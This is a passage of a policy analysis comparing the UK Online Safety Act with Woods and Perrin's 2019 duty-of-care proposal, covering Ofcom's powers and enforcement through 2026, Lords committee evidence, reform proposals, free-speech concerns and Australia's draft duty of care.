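Under the Act, Ofcom must treat the company as complying with its safety duty. The company has to keep its risk assessment up to date and, under the governance measures, report internally on the remaining risk. The fact that exposure stayed at 8% does not oblige it to produce a new plan. Ofcom can check whether the company understated a risk and so missed measures that should have applied. If the assessment is sound, Ofcom can either ask the company to do more voluntarily or change the code for everybody, which is slow. Ofcom began consulting on its latest package in spring 2025 and had not brought most of it into force by late November 2026.

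Suppose a rival replaces one of the code measures with its own method and cuts exposure from 8% to 3%. The rival is outside the safe harbour and must be ready to show that its method satisfies the duty. The fall would be good evidence, but the company that followed the code would still have firmer legal protection, despite its worse result.

### Ofcom's powers

Most of Ofcom's powers are at least as strong as those in the 2019 proposal. The maximum fine for a large company is much higher under the Act. A company with worldwide revenue of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, compared with £800 million at the rate Woods and Perrin suggested. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* quotes Ofcom's description of the Act's maximum fine.

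| Power | 2019 proposal | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Strong powers to demand information | Binding requests, audits, interviews and reports by independent experts |
| Fines | Up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Blocking | Doubtful in April; the December draft Bill let Ofcom order internet providers to cut off an operator in serious cases | Ofcom can ask a court to make payment, advertising or internet companies withdraw their services or block access |
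| Senior managers | Doubtful that prison was appropriate | Criminal liability for some failures, such as withholding information or disobeying certain child-protection decisions |
| Super-complaints | Approved advocacy groups could complain about harmful features of a service | Eligible bodies can complain about features or conduct, usually across more than one service |
| Ministers' role | Regulator independent of ministers | Ministers set category thresholds and strategic priorities, and can order changes to draft codes in exceptional cases |

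The Act is tougher on managers than Woods and Perrin wanted, although breaching a safety duty is not in itself a crime. Under the Act, a court must approve blocking, which their December 2019 draft did not require. This protects against the overblocking they feared but makes blocking somewhat slower.

The regulator is less independent than Woods and Perrin intended. Ofcom sends each code to the Secretary of State to lay before Parliament, as the UK Government's *Explanatory memorandum* to one set of changes records. The Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to modify a draft for exceptional reasons, on grounds that include national security and public safety. Ofcom must also have regard to ministers' strategic priorities. The UK Government's current statement includes safety by design, which Woods and Perrin would welcome, but another government could choose different priorities. However, ministers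 and Ofcom agreed on the category thresholds that exclude small, risky services. 5Rights notes that the Government approved Ofcom's advice.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Only two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000, or about 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom had concentrated on smaller services that posed specific risks, the vast majority of them overseas. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) response shows that £6.1 million of the fines imposed by the end of June fell on nine companies that were based abroad or did not state where they were based.

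Many of the cases concern age checks on pornography. In February 2026 Ofcom fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million for having no age checks, plus £50,000 for not answering an information request. In September 2026 Ofcom fined another provider £730,000 for the same two failings, and the site introduced age checks. Later that month Ofcom opened an investigation into Aylo, the company behind Pornhub.

A fine has limited force against a company with no assets in Britain. If a site now complies or has blocked UK users, Ofcom cannot get a court order against it merely for failing to pay. Griffiths suggested that Parliament should change this and allow orders against sites that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again. He also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom require a company to take urgent action on an interim basis, without waiting for a court.

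Ofcom often negotiates with the largest platforms. In April 2026 it formally demanded risk assessment records from certain services. It also concluded that Snap's assessment of illegal content on Snapchat did not accurately represent the risks, but gave the company a final chance to respond before opening an investigation, according to GRC Report. Snap, Meta and Roblox have promised new measures against grooming.

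In May 2026, X committed to reviewing suspected illegal hate and terrorism posts within 24 hours on average, assessing at least 85% of them within 48 hours and sending Ofcom figures every quarter, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. Ofcom announced in October 2026 that it had received the first report. Regular measurement against a target resembles the cycle in the 2019 proposal, but these targets measure how quickly X handles posts, and X could meet them without reducing the number of people who see illegal hate.

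Ofcom's formal investigations over 18 months have involved more than 100 apps and other services. One concerns whether TikTok protects children from harmful content. Another concerns X, after people used its chatbot Grok to make and share sexualised images of real people. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the X investigation to the company's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, has announced a review of the regulator's online safety work, which will examine how its approach to compliance could do more for users, particularly children.

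## How the difference has been judged

Woods, Perrin and Walsh welcomed the Act in September 2023 without mentioning that it lacked the general duty they had argued for in 2021. Their guide, published as the Bill finished its passage, listed twelve things the Act would do, including making companies understand the risks in the design of their services and "mitigate the most serious". They credited their work with civil society groups for changes on scam adverts, violence against women and girls, user controls, the categories of service and ministers' powers. They also took credit for getting the harms to children written into the Bill. They wanted more improvements, but the only gap they named was researchers' access to platforms' data.

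Perrin was just as positive at Royal Assent. Carnegie UK (2023) quoted him as saying that the Act would bring social media companies into line with other industries, though implementation would be key to its success. He credited Woods with the thinking behind it. The charity added that a statutory duty of care remained "at the core" of the Act. That fairly describes the Act's method, but not its scope.

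Some of this optimism depended on decisions that ministers and Ofcom had yet to make. The guide predicted that "bigger or riskier companies" would have greater responsibilities, but ministers later chose category thresholds that no small service can meet. By February 2024 the OSA Network (2024) was complaining that Ofcom's approach to illegal content ran counter to what Parliament had intended. After Ofcom published the final codes, the Network's *Statement on Ofcom's Illegal Harms Code of Practice* described the Act's purpose as making services assess and mitigate "the risk of foreseeable harm". That wording is close to the 2019 proposal's and broader than any duty in the Act. The dispute over Ofcom's caution is therefore partly about what duties the Act imposes.

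### The evidence of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, four people who had helped shape the Act gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Neither the witnesses nor the committee's members had had the opportunity to correct the transcript used here. The chair, Baroness Keeley, asked whether the Act could still achieve its aims or needed fundamental reform.

Sir Jeremy Wright, who was Culture Secretary when the government produced the Online Harms White Paper, said Woods and Perrin had persuaded him to base the law on principles because a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. He still thinks they were right, and he puts much of the blame on Ofcom, saying that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". His account fits the 2019 proposal better than it fits the Act, which contains lists of content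 and code measures.

Woods agreed with Wright about the approach, but said she had held assumptions, "which perhaps proved unfounded", about how far Ofcom would go without explicit instructions in the legislation. She pointed out that the codes concentrate on takedown systems and age checks, both of which the Act specifically requires. She would still keep the present framework, because if Parliament began replacing it, companies would have less reason to comply with the existing rules and everybody would have to wait again for new ones. She also thought the regime was hard to judge, since the codes had taken time to arrive and enforcement was only beginning.

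Her admission can support either design. If Ofcom acts only on explicit instructions from Parliament, a general duty in the Act might have given it the instruction it lacked. But a general duty is broadly worded, and a cautious regulator might still have written the same narrow codes. Narrow codes would have mattered less under the harm reduction cycle, in which the regulator would have judged companies by their results.

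Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft Bill and was briefly the minister responsible for it, made the more specific complaint that Ofcom misreads section 10, which sets out the safety duties on illegal content. In its written evidence, he said, Ofcom denies that platforms have any obligation to look for such content proactively. He believes the duty to prevent people from encountering illegal content requires platforms to look for it. He expected them to have systems that search for it before anyone complains, though he did not expect perfection. He contrasted the Act with Canada's Safe Social Media Act, which expressly rules out an obligation to scan proactively.

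The wording favours Collins up to a point, since a company cannot prevent people from seeing a video if it waits for them to report it. However, section 10 requires proportionate measures but does not prescribe scanning, so Ofcom decides where detection is justified. Ofcom already recommends hash matching for child abuse images. The Canadian comparison adds little, because a later law from another country is poor evidence of what the UK Parliament meant. On this point Collins may also want more than Woods and Perrin did in 2019, when they opposed any requirement to monitor users constantly.

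The fourth witness was Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded 5Rights and played a large part in the Bill's passage. Her foundation had made a similar complaint the year before in *Joint Civil Society Briefing Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), which accused Ofcom of "focusing heavily on content and takedown" when the government had made safety by design a priority. One of its examples was friend suggestions that recommend children's profiles to adults, a feature Ofcom could address without deciding whether any post is harmful. In the Hansard Society podcast interview *Beeban Kidron on how Parliament regulates Big Tech*, Kidron returned to the problem of getting regulators to implement legislation as intended.

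Ofcom had already answered the complaint about its pace. In written evidence that Smith quotes, it said it must consult, base decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies make representations, but was committed to working faster. Smith thinks this fairly describes what happens when Parliament leaves the detail to a regulator and then subjects it to safeguards. The 2019 proposal would have caused some of the same delay, since the regulator would have had to consult on its template for measuring harm.

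Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave MPs a related defence on 20 October, recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). He said Ofcom had spent about a year and a half writing codes and could not measure how companies responded or enforce anything until a code existed. That is a reasonable account of how Ofcom has worked under the Act. Woods and Perrin wanted companies to measure harm on their services first, and codes to be developed from the results.

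### What the exposure figures can show

Baroness Keeley based her question on Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published less than two weeks earlier. It was the first of the reports on this subject that section 63 of the Act requires from Ofcom at least every three years. As Keeley summarised it, children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's duties came into force. The duties took effect on 25 July 2025, so the finding applies to about April 2026. Ofcom had not yet decided on its latest package of code measures, and that month it was still demanding risk assessment records from some services.

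A flat figure has several possible explanations. The specific duties may miss the causes of harm, the codes may ask for too little, or companies may not be following them. Another explanation, which Wright gave the committee, is that harms are multiplying and regulation is only just keeping pace. An average can also hide opposite trends. Suppose 40% of children saw harmful content before the duties began and 40% still do, but exposure fell to 30% among the half using services that took every code measure and rose to 50% among the half using services that ignored the codes. That would suggest that the codes work and that the remedy is enforcement.

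If exposure had stayed at 40% on the compliant services too, the codes would be suspect, but the figures still could not show whether Ofcom had written weak codes or the Act had prevented it from writing stronger ones. That depends on what the Act means, which Collins and Ofcom dispute. The finding is a good reason to doubt that the regime had made children much safer by spring 2026, but it is little help in choosing between the Act and the 2019 proposal.

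Separate figures for each service, like those in the harm reduction cycle, would help more. The Act provides for transparency reports from categorised services, but Walsh said in a March 2026 presentation that Ofcom's notices requiring them were a year overdue. She counted age checks on pornography sites as a success because the ten most popular sites in the UK had introduced them, but said it was still unclear whether children were less likely to stumble across pornography elsewhere.

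### Proposals to change the Act

Ofcom has asked for changes to its enforcement powers. In the October 2026 letter, Griffiths proposed orders against sites that fail to pay fines, a lower threshold for interim court orders, and "dynamic orders" that could extend to mirror copies of a site without another hearing. These changes would help against evasive companies but would not add to any company's duties.

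The Online Safety Act Network's requests have grown. It first asked for small technical amendments in its submission on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. In January 2026 it published a ten-point plan, *Strengthening the Online Safety Act*. Walsh said the plan was meant to address the Act's complexity and its gaps over AI chatbots, Ofcom's narrow reading of risk assessment and the codes, the neglect of safety by design, and the regulatory emphasis on growth. When a parliamentarian asked about the plan in March, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that the department regularly engaged with civil society organisations.

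By the middle of the year, the Network and 47 partners, including Woods, had told the new Prime Minister that the Network's plan and a safety-by-design code "would be a start", in a joint statement on the website of the campaign group Check My Ads. They wanted the government to keep Labour's promise, made in opposition, to fill the gaps in the Act with a new Bill. They also proposed an annual Bill on digital media, data and communications, which a standing committee of both Houses would scrutinise. An annual Bill is compatible with Woods's warning against starting again, because yearly amendments could leave the framework in place. But companies would find it hard to plan around duties that Parliament might alter every year.

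Molly Rose Foundation's *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026) goes further. The Foundation is a suicide prevention charity created in memory of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online. It wants ministers first to amend the Act to remove the safe harbour, drop the requirement that code measures be clear and detailed, and strengthen companies' obligation to take reasonable steps against the risks they identify. A new Act would then introduce an overarching duty of care, requiring companies to address reasonably foreseeable harms. The Foundation's model is the Consumer Duty that the Financial Conduct Authority applies to financial firms, whereas Woods and Perrin's was workplace safety.

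The Foundation also wants to judge the regime by its results, as Woods and Perrin did, but it would make the regulator responsible for meeting the targets. Ofcom would have a duty to deliver measurable reductions in young people's exposure to harm. If it missed its own targets, it would have to write to the Secretary of State to explain why and how it would respond. This would make it harder for Ofcom to treat finishing a code as success. But a national target alone would not identify which company should change its service, so Ofcom would still need something like the company-by-company measurements proposed in 2019.

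The Foundation illustrates the need for a general duty with "Com groups", online networks that groom children into self-harm, sexual abuse and sometimes suicide. It argues that the Act treats child abuse, suicide and terrorism as separate threats, while these groups combine them and move between platforms. Much of what the groups do is already criminal, and companies must already assess whether criminals use their services for priority offences, which weakens the example. A general duty could make a company look at the whole pattern instead of treating each part as a separate offence. It would not obviously make companies work together, as the Foundation hopes, because each would owe the duty only for its own service.

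Child protection organisations jointly called for an overarching duty in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Growing up in the online world* (May 2026). The foundation (IWF) finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed. The organisations believe that the Act "still has enormous potential" and want to add the duty to it rather than start afresh. They also ask for a "stay-down" rule, and for an amendment to Schedule 11 so that the illegal content duties cover high-risk platforms of every size. Those duties already cover small platforms, but changing Schedule 11 could bring small platforms under the extra duties for categorised services.

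Most of these campaigners focus mainly on children, for whom the Act already comes closest to the 2019 design. The Act falls further short of that design on harm to adults and to society as a whole, which the fact-checking charity Full Fact addresses in *Our policy calls*. Full Fact objects that the Act lost its duty on legal content harmful to adults and concentrates on harm to individuals, which leaves out much of the collective damage that misinformation can do. A new duty covering only children would not address these objections.

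### The danger to lawful speech

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech, thinks the Act already does too much. Its *Online Safety Act Parliamentary Petition Debate Briefing* (2025) supports "sensible measures" to protect children, but says that platforms are censoring the wrong posts, small sites are closing, and users face unsafe age checks. The group blames both the wording of the Act and how it is interpreted. In *How to Fix the Online Safety Act*, a report with 41 recommendations, the group argues that Parliament and Ofcom should start from human rights law. The sources it suggests include the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance on when speech amounts to incitement.

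Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, gave the Lords committee examples collected by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team. After the children's duties took effect, X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or graphic images. X lifted the restriction after the BBC got in touch. It also restricted footage of a parliamentary speech about grooming gangs, although anyone could watch the speech on Parliament's website. The examples cannot show how common such mistakes are, but they do show a platform limiting access to news and politics, where mistakes matter most. Section 22 of the Act requires services to have particular regard to freedom of expression, but this did not prevent these mistakes.

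It is less clear whether a general duty would have done better. These mistakes seem to come from sorting posts by subject and restricting whatever resembles violence, and a company can often change its design instead. But a company that could be fined for any foreseeable harm to a child might restrict the same footage to be safe.

Under either design, small sites would have difficulty working out what the law required of them. Smith cites a government estimate that the Act would cover 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. A general duty would give a volunteer running a hobby forum less law to read, and Woods and Perrin would have expected less of a small forum. But the volunteer would still have to work out what was reasonable, perhaps without being able to afford a lawyer.

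### Australia's proposed duty of care

Australia can be compared with Britain because its government published a draft Bill for a Digital Duty of Care in September 2026. The Online Safety Act Network had been recommending such a duty for some time. In a submission on Australia's rules, the Network (2024) said British experience suggested that a statutory duty would protect more people, more effectively, and could build on the work of Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Britain had by then drafted and debated such a law but had seen almost none of its results, since the first codes came into force only in March 2025.

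Walsh and Woods also advised the independent review of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. In the Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, they described the 2018 version of Woods and Perrin's proposal as the framework for the UK Act. According to the Australian Government's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, the review found that Australia relied too heavily on removing harmful material and on unenforceable expectations. The review cited Britain and the European Union as places that had moved to systemic regulation. It recommended an overarching duty of care, which the UK Act had left out, supported by more detailed obligations.

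The Australian Government backed a single overarching duty in its April 2026 response to the review. The following month, the Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) described a duty that would require companies to take reasonable steps and run effective systems, and would be limited to serious harm. The reasonable-steps standard is close to Woods and Perrin's, but the duty would cover less harm than theirs, because they wanted to include distress that falls short of psychiatric injury. It could still protect an adult whose feed fills with mild posts about self-harm, if the effect of the whole feed is serious.

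A law based on a general duty can still be long. In the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the main amendments creating the duty take up more than forty pages. The draft also keeps powers to order the removal of particular material, but repeals the industry codes and standards made under the older content scheme. The Australian government therefore planned to combine a general duty with more specific rules, much as Woods, Perrin and Walsh recommended for Britain in 2021.

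The review also heard from Husovec and Al Fihri, who feared that courts could turn such a duty into a catch-all for civil claims over anything third parties do online, unless the law confined it to companies' systems. They suggested considering explicit exemptions from liability, like those in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Woods and Perrin had dealt with much of this risk in 2019 by leaving enforcement to the regulator and giving individuals no right to sue for breach of the duty.
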